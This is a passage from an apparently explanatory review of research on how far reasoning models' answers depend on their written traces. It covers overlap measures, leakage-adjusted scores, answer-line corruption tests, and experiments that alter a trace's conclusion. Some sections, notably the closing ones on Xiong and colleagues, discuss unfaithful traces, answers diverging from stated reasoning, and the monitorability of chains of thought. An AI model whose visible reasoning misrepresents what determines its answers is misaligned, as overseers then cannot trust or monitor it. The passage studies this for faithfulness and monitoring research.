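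Models leave some of the content of their traces out of their outputs. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classified the steps in both using a scheme that teachers use to distinguish kinds of thinking. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces but 5.4% of those in the outputs. Recall and the application of known methods together made up nearly three quarters of the output steps. The outputs were concise worked solutions, not essays, but a model writing an essay would probably also leave out remarks such as "that's too obvious". Few words from its deliberation would then appear in the essay, even if that deliberation determined what the essay said.

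### Drafts in code and drawings

Code offers a clear example of a finished draft in a trace. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) describes a case in which a model wrote 7,430 tokens of thinking before a solution of 12 lines and 103 tokens. The trace already contained the complete function, followed by another 211 tokens. The draft was about as long as the output, made up less than 2% of the trace, and ended about 97% of the way through. In a truncation test, cutting the last 100 tokens would leave the function in place, while cutting the last 400 would probably remove it. If the output changed sharply between those two points, the most obvious explanation would be the loss of the code.

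One example doesn't show how common this is, and other work suggests that the habit varies. According to *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), models sometimes write scaffold code before the final code, but not always, and they may go straight from a plan to the finished code without reviewing it. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) found that two DeepSeek-R1 models typically designed a solution, planned how to implement it, and then verified it. Checking therefore seems to be normal in code traces, unlike in the writing traces that Liu and colleagues examined.

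A draft in the trace also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined ASCII art, which DeepSeek-R1 often sketched while thinking. The model seldom improved a sketch. It usually abandoned it and started again, or went back to reasoning in words, and its final picture was often inconsistent with the sketches. ASCII art is hard for language models, so R1 may have had no sketch worth copying. A good essay draft is much easier to produce, and a model has less reason to discard one.

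### Books that depart from their plans

Novels are the longest outputs that researchers have compared with a written plan. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books. They had other models summarise each book's scenes, chapters and overall story, then reversed this order for training. Given a request, the trained model writes a short preview, a book plan and chapter plans before the text they describe.

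They tested it on 360 requests and rated how closely each chapter followed its own plan on a scale from 1 to 7, then converted the ratings to percentages. Chapter 1 scored 73.1%, or about 5.4 out of 7, and chapter 2 scored 65.4%. Later chapters ranged from 37.2% to 65.5% and trended downward, and the last chapter they evaluated scored 50.8%. These percentages are converted ratings, so 50.8% does not mean that half of the planned events took place.

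Zierstek and colleagues attribute the drop after chapter 1 to the model planning the first chapter directly from the book plan and writing it before planning the others. They take the later decline as a sign that the plans have less influence as the context gets longer. The first chapter also followed the book plan much less closely than its own chapter plan, with scores of 39.2% for original stories and 31.1% for fan fiction. A first chapter can carry out only a small part of a plan for a whole novel, which may explain some of the gap.

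The plans resemble a reasoning trace in that the same model writes them in the same sequence as the prose, so they are in its context when it writes the prose. They differ from an essay trace in length and content. The training sequences averaged about 107,000 tokens, so a plan can be a long way from the prose it is meant to guide. The plans are largely short notes on events, characters and style. They contain decisions but little of the reasoning behind them, and few of their sentences could appear in a novel unchanged.

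The scores therefore show that a model can drift from instructions it wrote for itself, but it might still copy a 300-word draft just above the essay, where copying is easier. It is also hard to know how much of the agreement comes from the plan, since a request for a murder mystery will produce a body and a detective whether or not the chapter plan mentions them. Scoring each chapter against the plan from another run on the same request would be a useful check.

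### Measuring shared wording

For an essay with a draft in its trace, a program can count the words they share. Suppose the high street draft opens with this sentence:

> Our high street is older than the car, and it would do well without it.

And suppose the final essay opens like this:

> This high street is older than the car, and shoppers would do well without it.

The draft and the final sentence each have 15 words. The simplest measure of reuse counts shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The final sentence contains 14 pairs of neighbouring words, such as "high street" and "street is". Eleven of them are also in the draft, a bigram overlap of 79%. Of its 12 four-word runs, 7 (58%) are in the draft. Longer runs are a stricter test because changing one word breaks up to four four-word runs but at most two pairs.

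The longest common subsequence is the longest list of words that occur in both sentences in the same order, even if other words come between them. Here it is "high street is older than the car and" followed by "would do well without it", which is 13 words, or 87% of the final sentence.

Coverage and density come from research on automatic summarization, where they describe how much a summary copies from an article. The program starts at the first word of the output and looks for the longest run beginning there that also occurs somewhere in the source. It records the run as a fragment and continues from the word after it. If there is no match, it moves on by one word. In the example, "This" has no match, the next eight words form a fragment, "shoppers" has no match, and the last five words form another fragment. With |*Y*| for the number of words in the output and |*f*| for the number in a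 fragment, the two measures are:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{f} |f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{f} |f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of the output's words that belong to a fragment, here (8 + 5)/15, or 87%. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, counting unmatched words as zero, here (64 + 25)/15, or 5.9. If the same 13 words had matched only one at a time, coverage would still be 87%, but density would fall to 0.9. Density would be 15 for an exact copy of the sentence and 300 for an exact copy of a 300-word essay.

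Three other possible openings show how the measures behave:

- **Clauses swapped:** "Shoppers would do well without it, and this high street is older than the car."
- **Meaning reversed:** "Our high street is older than the car, and it would not do well without it."
- **Paraphrase:** "People shopped here long before anyone drove, and they would still shop here if no one did."

| Final sentence | Shared pairs | Shared runs of four | Longest common subsequence | Coverage | Density |
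|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 79% | 58% | 87% | 87% | 5.9 |
| Clauses swapped | 71% | 50% | 47% | 87% | 5.0 |
| Meaning reversed | 87% | 69% | 94% | 94% | 8.6 |
| Paraphrase | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 0.1 |

Swapping the clauses leaves coverage unchanged but nearly halves the longest common subsequence, which depends on word order. The sentence with the opposite meaning scores highest on every measure. The paraphrase makes the same argument as the draft but scores almost nothing, because the only words they share are "and" and "would".

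Measures of shared wording can miss paraphrase, which is a serious gap because content copying includes rewording. A model could follow its draft sentence by sentence, reword each one, and appear to have ignored the draft. So although high overlap is good evidence that two texts share wording, low overlap doesn't rule out copying.

### Why overlap needs a baseline

The source in the example was a single sentence, but a real trace may have thousands of words. It will contain "the", "and" and "would" whether or not the model reuses its draft, so coverage would be high for almost any essay. Even longer phrases can match without any copying. If the prompt is about closing a high street to cars, "close the high street to" will appear in both the trace and the essay.

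Traces for the same problem share much of their wording. Song, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling*, used this repetition to speed up text generation. Their method guesses the next few tokens from phrases the model has already written, and the model then checks the guesses. They measured how often phrases recur in traces sampled from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the competition problems of AIME 2024. Across 16 traces, up to 97% of pairs of tokens and 80% of runs of four tokens appeared more than once. Over 90% of pairs did so even with only two traces.

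These figures probably overstate how much one trace shares with another. Song and colleagues counted a run as recurring if it appeared at least twice anywhere in the set, so repetition within a single trace counted too. Mathematics also reuses symbols and stock phrases more than an essay is likely to. Still, an overlap of, say, 60% between an essay and its trace shouldn't be read as 60% copied, because some of that overlap would exist between the essay and a trace the model never saw.

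A better test would compare each essay with its own trace and with other traces for the same prompt. With 16 samples, there are 16 matched pairs of trace and essay and 240 mismatched ones. If *o*(*Y*ᵢ, *T*ⱼ) is the overlap between essay *i* and trace *j*, the quantity of interest is the excess:

$$\text{excess} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\; o(Y_i, T_i) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\; o(Y_i, T_j)$$

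Suppose the essays share 55% of their four-word runs with their own traces and 20% with traces from other essays. The 20% reflects the subject, the prompt and the model's usual style, and the remaining 35 percentage points are specific to the matched pairs. The traces should be about equally long, or cut to the same length, because a longer trace offers more chances for a match. Removing phrases that occur in the prompt would also help.

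Part of the excess could still come from the choice of thesis. An essay arguing for closure will share more phrases with a trace that favors closure than with one that opposes it, even if neither trace contains a draft. Comparing the essay only with mismatched traces that have the same thesis would remove most of this effect. Scoring the trace's draft text and reasons separately would then show which the essay resembles more.

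A single overlap score can't establish that the draft influenced the essay, since the two might be alike because the same model wrote both in response to the same prompt. Comparing essays with other traces from the same prompt is more informative. If essays consistently resemble their own traces more than the others, something in the trace must have affected their wording. That could be an outline rather than the draft, since a detailed outline could lead the model to write nearly the same sentence in both the draft and the essay. To find out whether the model used the draft itself, an experimenter would have to remove or change the draft and leave the outline alone.

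## Short-answer experiments that separate the stated answer from the steps

When the output is a short answer, an experimenter can remove or change the line that states it and leave the rest of the trace alone. Researchers have done this with arithmetic problems and commonsense questions, and others have tracked when the answer first appears in a trace. Separating the answer from the steps was already difficult before long reasoning traces, when researchers tried to score explanations that merely restated the answer.

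### Explanations that restate the answer

Around 2020, several teams were training models to answer a question and explain the answer in a sentence. One way to judge such an explanation is to check whether an observer who reads it can predict the model's answer. But an explanation like "the answer is exhaustion" passes this test perfectly without giving any reason for the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score, LAS, that corrects for this.

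Their observer, which they call a simulator, is another language model (T5-Base) that they trained to predict the first model's answers. During training they randomly hid the question or the explanation, so that the same simulator could later make three predictions for each case:

- from the question and the explanation together
- from the question alone
- from the explanation alone

An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from it without the question. One question in the study asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. The explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, which is enough to guess the answer.

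The score measures how much the explanation helps beyond the question. For each case *i*, the gain *g*ᵢ is 1 if the simulator is right with the explanation and wrong without it, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if the explanation makes no difference. LAS averages the gain within the non-leaking cases and within the leaking cases, and then averages the two results:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-leaking}} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{leaking}} g_i\Big)$$

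Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of cases in the two groups. Both groups have equal weight, so the leaking cases cannot dominate the score just because there are more of them.

An invented example shows how this can change the verdict. Two models each answer 100 questions, and the simulator can predict 60 of each model's answers from the question alone. The first model's explanations nearly always restate its answer, while the second's more often give background information. The table shows how many answers the simulator predicts without and with the explanation.

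| | Leaking cases | Non-leaking cases | Overall gain | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that restates | 54 → 90 of 90 (+40 points) | 6 → 4 of 10 (−20 points) | +34 points | 10 |
| Model that gives background | 24 → 38 of 40 (+35 points) | 36 → 45 of 60 (+15 points) | +23 points | 25 |

The first model looks better on the overall gain and worse on LAS, because its few explanations that don't leak mislead the simulator.

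Hase and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study. On a set of commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3% of answers with one model's explanations and 90.1% with human-written ones, but the model's explanations had an LAS score of −1.3 percentage points, compared with 14.7 for the human ones. The researchers don't regard leaking as a fault in itself, since they estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in that dataset leak, and about 97% in another.

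The correction depends on the simulator detecting the leaks. Three of the researchers did the simulator's task on 600 cases, and they could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

Grouping the cases also leaves the leak in place within the leaking group, where an explanation can still earn a gain just by restating the answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tested this with what they call vacuous rationales, which turn the question and answer into a single statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." LAS gave these quite high scores. Their own metric, REV, uses the vacuous statement as the baseline:

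$$\text{REV} = \log p(y \mid r, b) - \log p(y \mid b)$$

where *y* is the answer, *r* is the explanation and *b* is the vacuous statement. The two probabilities come from two separately trained evaluation models. An explanation that adds nothing to the bare statement scores about zero. *RORA* (2024) also measures new information, but trains its evaluation model to be robust to cues that a small model could exploit to guess the answer.

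A leaked label is fairly easy to control for because there is only one thing to look for. An essay trace might contain the thesis in one line, the order of the points in the outline, and most of the sentences in the draft, so no single yes-or-no test could show whether it leaks. The vacuous statement also has no one-sentence equivalent for an essay. The closest equivalent would be the draft itself, and REV would then measure what the reasons add to the draft. For the invented high street essay, they added 2 nats, which doesn't include any influence the reasons had on the draft. These scores also measure what an observer can learn from an explanation, which may differ from what the model used.

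### Replacing the letters with asterisks

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested how a model uses its own steps by removing their content. The task for GPT-4 was to decode words written in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, for example, "fgnl" decodes to "stay". GPT-4 scored zero for most shift sizes when asked for the word directly, but averaged 32% when it decoded one letter per line before giving the word.

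The researchers then told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In a second version, they also told it to think of the correct letter without writing it down. In both versions, accuracy was similar to when GPT-4 was asked directly. They concluded that GPT-4 needed the written letters as context for its answer, and that telling it to think silently did not help. The experiment was done before developers commonly trained models to write long reasoning traces, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

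This experiment shows that the written text mattered, but not how GPT-4 used it. In this task, the letters are both the results of the reasoning and the pieces of the answer. GPT-4 could get "stay" by copying the letters at the ends of the lines, "s", "t", "a" and "y", so the asterisks removed the text it could copy as well as the results of the reasoning.

GPT-4 did more than copy in the same study. With common words and a shift of 13, the letters in its steps were wrong in 84 of 100 cases, but it gave the correct word in 55 of those. With improbable strings and a shift of 4, it decoded all the letters correctly in 21 cases but gave the wrong answer in 14 of them. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to a preference for likely words, so that a model whose steps end in "STAZ" might answer "STAY". GPT-4's memory of the 13-place shift, which is common online, may also have helped it with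 that shift. The final answer therefore depended on both the written letters and the model's expectations, and the asterisk test cannot separate copying the letters from reasoning with them.

### Deleting the line that states the answer

Arithmetic problems make it easier to separate the stated answer from the steps, because the answer often has its own line. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) worked mostly with GSM8K, the arithmetic set in the LIFT and mediation experiments. He gave models a question and a correct worked solution that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", and asked for the final answer. He then corrupted the first, middle or final third of the solution by swapping plus and minus, adding one to numbers, or making similar changes. Corrupting the final third also changed the stated answer.

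Next he deleted the answer line, kept all the steps, and repeated the test. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters.

| Corrupted part | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Final third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

With the answer line in place, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, and corrupting the other parts did no harm. Without the answer line, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the original effect came from the line itself rather than the last steps of the reasoning.

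Garcia calls this a 19-fold reduction, but the exact ratio is uncertain. His 95% confidence interval for the smaller drop runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, which alone allows a reduction of anywhere from about 11-fold to 95-fold. He also gives the sample size for the 76-point drop as 100 questions in some places and 300 in others. Neither problem affects the main finding, because the gap between 76 and 4 points is so large.

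The right-hand column also contains some evidence that the model used the steps. With the final third corrupted and the answer line gone, the model still got 92% right, compared with 6% from the question alone. It must have got useful information from the earlier steps, and probably worked out the ending again. No third of the solution was essential, though, which may mean the model could repair any one third from the other two.

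A synthetic set of 60 problems gives a clearer sign of reliance on steps. The early steps of each solution extract the quantities needed, and the final steps never state the answer. Phi-3-mini, a model of similar size, scored 80.0% with the intact solution, 3.3% when Garcia corrupted the first third, and 70.0% when he corrupted the final third. This result fits better with a model that calculates from the steps when it has no answer to copy, because the first third contains the quantities rather than the answer. Garcia instead takes the result as support for the view that corruption tests locate the text of the answer.

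### Problems with the gap

The placeholder Garcia used to replace the deleted answer line affected the results. His first was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With it, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers, and its accuracy was 6%. Phi-3-mini did the same with 58 of 100. A more neutral sentence, "The calculation above gives the result.", raised Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy to 27.3%, still far below its 60.6% with the original answer line. Corrupting the final third then improved its accuracy by 11.7 points, presumably because this also disrupted the placeholder.

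To avoid this problem, Garcia looked at the 76 questions out of 300 that Qwen 2.5-7B answered correctly both with and without the answer line. On these, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by 97.4 percentage points with the line and by 10.5 without it. This agrees with the first comparison, but Garcia chose the subset after seeing the results and treats it as secondary evidence. Deleting a draft from an essay trace would probably cause a similar problem, since a trace that breaks off after "Here is my draft:" is also unusual input for a model.

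### Crossing the steps with the answer line

In another experiment, Garcia avoided gaps by changing the steps and the answer line independently. Each could be right or wrong, giving four combinations. The table shows Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on 300 questions for each combination.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

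Corrupting the steps would be the only change that affected accuracy if the model only calculated from them, whereas changing the answer line would be the only one that did if the model only copied it. Changing the answer line lowers accuracy by 60 points when the steps are correct and by 93 when they are corrupted, an average of 76.5. Corrupting the steps lowers it by 5 points when the answer line is correct and by 38 when it is wrong, an average of 21.5.

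Garcia concludes that the answer line dominates, and on average it does. He also compares its effect with the small effect of the steps when the answer line is correct. But a model can then get full marks by copying, so the steps have almost no chance to make a difference. The right-hand column, where the answer line is wrong, is more informative. Correct steps raise accuracy there from 2% to 40%, so the model sometimes used them to override the wrong answer line. In the other cases with correct steps, it almost always repeated the wrong answer it had read.

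Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, showed the same pattern on 150 questions for each combination of steps and answer line. When the answer line was correct, its accuracy was 100% with correct steps and 98.7% with corrupted ones. When the answer line was wrong, its accuracy fell to 35.3% with correct steps and 4.7% with corrupted ones. When a wrong answer line followed correct steps, the model gave that line's answer 64.7% of the time.

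The design is well suited to distinguishing copying from reasoning because it measures both in the same experiment, along with how each depends on the other. In principle, an experimenter could do the same with essays by pairing each version of the reasons with each version of the draft.

### A wrong answer after correct steps

The most direct test of whether a model follows the steps or the stated answer is to give it correct steps with a wrong answer line, and Garcia ran this test on ten models. The table leaves out Phi-3-mini, which got only a third of the questions right even when the whole solution was correct.

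| Model | Accuracy with a correct answer line | Accuracy with a wrong answer line | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100% | 93% | 6% |
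| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The smaller models mostly repeated the stated answer, although they could usually work out the right one from the steps alone. Given only the steps, Qwen 2.5-7B reached the right number in 99% of cases, if answers with a stray minus sign count as correct. The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repeated the stated answer at least as often as the other 7-billion-parameter models.

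The figures for individual models vary with the scoring, the prompts and the experimental design. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 100% of the time if minus signs are ignored. If the sign has to match, the rate falls to 30%, though accuracy remains zero. With a different version of the prompts, the model followed the wrong line in 59% of cases and answered correctly in 41%. Qwen3-8B scored 73% here and 64.7% in the crossed design.

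Larger models followed the wrong line less often, but size is not the only factor. The three models with about 14 billion parameters followed it between 6% and 48% of the time, partly because Garcia didn't use the same version of the prompts for all of them. Training to follow instructions does not seem to cause models to follow the wrong line, since Qwen 2.5-7B did so 90% of the time without that training and 59% with it on the same questions.

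Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. A neutral sentence at the end had no such effect, so the effect depended on both the stated answer and its position at the end. A draft also tends to come last in an essay trace, where a model may be most likely to use it, but no one seems to have tested whether the effect of position extends to long drafts.

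The effect also occurs when the answers are not numbers. On 150 commonsense questions with answers such as "the fire grows", Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong answer in 76% of cases.

### Calculating while writing, copying while reading

Garcia argues that these results don't show that the steps are useless, because what a model does while it writes a solution is different from what it does when it reads a finished one.

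To study the writing stage, he let Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 problems and ran a truncation test after each step. Accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after the first, 14% after the second, 27% after the third, and 56% with the complete solution. Of the problems the model eventually got right, it could answer only 3.5% after one step. When he instead gave the model more and more of a correct solution, accuracy rose from 2% to 77% after four steps and to 99% with the whole solution.

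The model therefore needed the intermediate results to reach the answer, which is a form of reasoning reliance, rather than having the answer at the start and writing the steps to justify it. When it read a complete solution, however, it tended to take the answer from the last line instead of working it out again. These findings are compatible and unsurprising, since there is little point in repeating a calculation whose result is already given.

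In the high street example, the effect with the draft held fixed, which tests only the reading stage, differed from the effect with the draft rewritten. Garcia's results are evidence that a similar difference occurs with short answers.

Most of his experiments test only how models read solutions, because he supplied the solutions. He partly addresses this limitation with a test in which Qwen 2.5-3B read 147 of its own correct solutions, each changed to end with a wrong answer. The model followed the wrong answer in 69% of cases, about as often as with solutions from the dataset. But it still read its old solution as part of a new prompt. Experiments that edit the conclusion of a reasoning model's own trace and then let the model continue are closer to normal use.

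### How far the result reaches

Garcia's study is a single-author preprint that tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Both effects almost disappeared in the largest, Qwen 2.5-32B. It followed the wrong answer line in 1 case out of 100, and without an answer line it scored 100% whether or not the final third was corrupted. The study tested no larger model, so it gives no direct evidence about the largest current models.

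A model that rejects a wrong sum in its chain of thought might still copy a draft written there, because it can check the sum against the steps but has no correct thesis to check the draft against. This is an inference, since the study included no long outputs.

Garcia presents part of his work as a replication of the 2023 tests by Lanham and colleagues, using his own data and models, but his method differs from theirs. In the 2023 test that added mistakes, the model rewrote everything after the error, so the old answer line was not kept. Garcia left the other steps unchanged. His criticism therefore applies most directly to tests that change one part of a trace and keep everything after it, such as the static variant in the LIFT experiments.

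He proposes three controls for any corruption test:

1. Ask the question without a trace. If accuracy is about the same, the model may not need the trace, and the test says little about which steps matter.
2. Record where the trace states the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

He also recommends repeating the test after deleting the answer line. If a different part of the trace then appears most important, the first result was due to the answer's location.

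For essays, the second control is the easiest to adopt because a researcher can record where the draft begins and how much of the output it covers. To use the first control, the researcher would have to compare a decision, such as the choice of thesis, instead of accuracy. Corrupting each third separately would help only if the researcher knew which third contained the draft.

### What another model can use before the answer appears

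Garcia's answer line is always in the same place, but in a reasoning model's own trace the answer may appear halfway through, followed by checks and second thoughts. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) located the point where the answer appears and examined what was useful before and after it.

The researchers gave traces written by three stronger models to four weaker ones. They divided each trace into ten consecutive pieces of roughly equal length and gave the receiving model the first piece, then the first two, and so on. In one condition, they closed the trace and made the receiver answer immediately. In the other, the receiver could continue the reasoning before answering.

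With the complete trace, the receivers nearly matched the models that had written it. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME competition problems, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions that require specialist knowledge), and 3.63 on ZebraLogic (puzzles that ask who lives in which house and owns what). One receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 15.6% of the AIME problems without a trace, while the models that wrote the traces solved between 70% and 84%. A model that weak is very unlikely to have followed every derivation, so it probably copied many of the answers from the text.

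For each problem, Cheng and colleagues noted the first portion of the trace that led the receiver to the right answer, and whether the trace had already stated the complete answer by then. The table covers only problems that the original model got right and that the receiver also got right at some point.

| Task | First success before the complete answer appeared, when forced to answer | First success before the complete answer appeared, when allowed to continue |
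|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | not given |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, receivers that had to answer at once almost never succeeded until the answer was in the text. The four receivers also scored about the same at every point despite their very different abilities, as one would expect if they could all answer only once the same number had appeared. When they could continue, most first succeeded earlier. The team detected answers on AIME by searching for the correct number, which might appear earlier as an intermediate result. Any such coincidences would make both AIME figures in the table too low.

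A receiver might have solved some of the problems without the earlier part of the trace, so the 88.1% doesn't show that it helped in every case. A more convincing analysis covers 494 AIME cases in which the receiver failed without any of the trace but succeeded with a portion that did not yet contain the answer. Another model classified what each portion provided. In 47.6% of cases it was mainly an approach, such as treating a game with tokens as a search for losing positions. In 47.4% it was concrete progress, such as a derived equation, and the rest were mixed or unclear. The researchers checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 42, so the even split is only approximate, but steps without a stated answer can clearly help another model.

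Once the chain of thought states the answer, a receiver's success is much harder to interpret, because it could come from following the derivation or from repeating the number. The forced condition on AIME suggests that repeating the number is enough to succeed.

On MMLU-Pro, the receivers already differed in accuracy before they were given any of the trace, and the stronger ones generally stayed ahead until near the end. Much of their early success seems to have come from their own knowledge. A model could also draw on its own knowledge for much of an essay on a familiar subject.

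ZebraLogic is probably the best guide to longer outputs, because its answers have many parts, which the trace states gradually. Receivers that had to answer immediately first succeeded when the trace had stated an average of 82.8% of the parts, compared with 37.7% for receivers that could continue the reasoning. The first group could fill in a few missing parts, while the second could solve the rest of the puzzle from far fewer stated parts.

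An essay also appears in the trace in stages, so there may be no single point at which it becomes available to copy. Stopping the trace before the draft would not prevent further reasoning either. The receivers in the forced condition had to give an integer, a letter or a completed grid at once, but a model made to start its essay immediately can still work out part of the argument as it writes.

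## Experiments that change the conclusion of a trace

A reasoning model usually writes an explanation after its trace and before its answer, so it has a second chance to work on the problem. If an experimenter changes the conclusion of the trace, the model can repeat the new conclusion, go back to an earlier one or solve the problem again.

### Steps, conclusion and answer

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the steps of a trace affect its conclusion and whether the final answer follows that conclusion. The paper uses "thinking draft" to mean the whole reasoning trace.

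The experiments used six open models. Four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The other two, QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B (OR1), were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is right. The questions were 198 graduate-level science problems from GPQA Diamond and 88 questions on global facts from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the main comparison, every model read the same traces, written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

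The team tested the steps by inserting a misleading one and letting the model continue the trace. The inserted step either relabelled the answer options or put an error into the option the trace had chosen. A trace passed if the model openly rejected the step and kept its conclusion, or accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. Average pass rates on GPQA ranged from 46% to 58%. Pass rates depended heavily on how the step was presented. With relabelled options, QwQ passed 69% of the time when the step was presented as "a reliable external correction" and 40% when it looked like a routine second look at the options. In one failure, QwQ read the new labels but kept using the old ones without comment.

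### Changing the last lines

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the answer follows the conclusion by making the trace end with a wrong option. In the "direct" version, they added two sentences that named the option as the final answer without giving a reason. In the "plausible" version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short argument for the option in the style of the trace. The model then answered twice, once after writing an explanation and once immediately.

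With *x* for the question, *T*′ for the altered trace, *G* for the explanation and *M* for the model's answer, the two measures are:

$$\text{draft reliance} = \mathbb{1}\big[M(x,T',G) = M(x,T',\varnothing)\big] \qquad \text{draft-answer consistency} = \mathbb{1}\big[M(x,T') = \text{conclusion of } T'\big]$$

Each is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. Draft reliance is the share of cases in which the explanation does not change the answer, and consistency is the share in which the answer matches the altered conclusion. The table gives the results on GPQA in percent, and its first four columns of figures show consistency under each condition.

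| Model | Direct, after explaining | Direct, immediate | Plausible, after explaining | Plausible, immediate | Average consistency | Draft reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 23 | 77 | 20 | 39 | 40 | 49 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 41 | 72 | 27 | 34 | 44 | 68 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 24 | 47 | 54 | 60 | 46 | 71 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 17 | 40 | 43 | 63 | 41 | 67 |
| QwQ-32B | 17 | 12 | 21 | 28 | 20 | 84 |
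| OR1-32B | 15 | 24 | 28 | 54 | 30 | 67 |

Writing an explanation changed the answer in 29% to 51% of cases for every model except QwQ. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain the changes. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models do additional computation in the answer stage, and that anyone who monitors traces should monitor this stage too. Explanations had less effect on MMLU, perhaps because some were very short. The 14-billion-parameter model's explanations averaged 14 tokens, and it gave the same answer with and without them 93% of the time.

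The two models trained with reinforcement learning had the lowest average consistency. QwQ had 19.54% on GPQA and 13.39% on MMLU, and OR1 had 29.94% and 49.63%. OR1 is better evidence about the effect of training because its developers made it from the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. Its consistency was 10.88 percentage points lower than that model's on GPQA and 32.12 points lower on MMLU.

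A model could score 100% on draft reliance while ignoring the trace, if it answered from the question both times. QwQ scored 84% on GPQA. Its answers seldom depended on the explanation, but they also seldom matched the altered conclusion, so the score can't mean that the end of the trace determined its answers.

### High and low consistency

The direct version names a wrong option without supporting it, while the steps before it still support the original answer. A model that adopts the wrong option is therefore copying the last line or obeying it. The 7-billion-parameter model adopted the wrong option in 77% of cases when it had to answer immediately and in 23% when it could explain first. Garcia found similarly high rates in answer-line experiments with small models that only had to report a final number.

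When a model follows the plausible version, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might be persuaded by the argument or might just repeat the option at the end of it. Comparing the two versions helps a little, since both end by naming the wrong option. In immediate answers, adding the argument raised the 32-billion-parameter distilled model's consistency from 40% to 63%, which suggests that the reasons had some effect, but it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's consistency from 77% to 39%. The two versions also differ in length and in how abruptly they contradict the text before them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

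Low consistency has at least three possible causes:

- The model noticed that the new conclusion didn't follow from the steps and corrected it.
- The model disregarded the trace and answered from its own knowledge.
- The model copied the original conclusion, which the direct version leaves in the trace.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting a wrong conclusion can improve accuracy, but they wanted to measure consistency, not correctness. Their score doesn't distinguish between the three causes. When QwQ had to answer immediately, with no room to write out a correction, it matched the direct conclusion only 12% of the time, so any correction must have happened without written reasoning. Garcia's control without a trace would help show whether QwQ was using its own knowledge.

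### The same measures during training

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) applied both measures to models at different stages of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or mixtures of these. They mainly studied monitorability, measured by how well another model could detect from the trace whether a misleading hint had influenced the answer.

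Versions of Qwen3-4B with higher monitorability also tended to score higher when the researchers altered the conclusion of a trace. The correlation was strong on most of the five question sets. For the smaller model, it held for mathematics but was less reliable for general knowledge. Xiong and colleagues take this agreement as support for their hint-based score, which relies on changing the prompt rather than the end of the trace.

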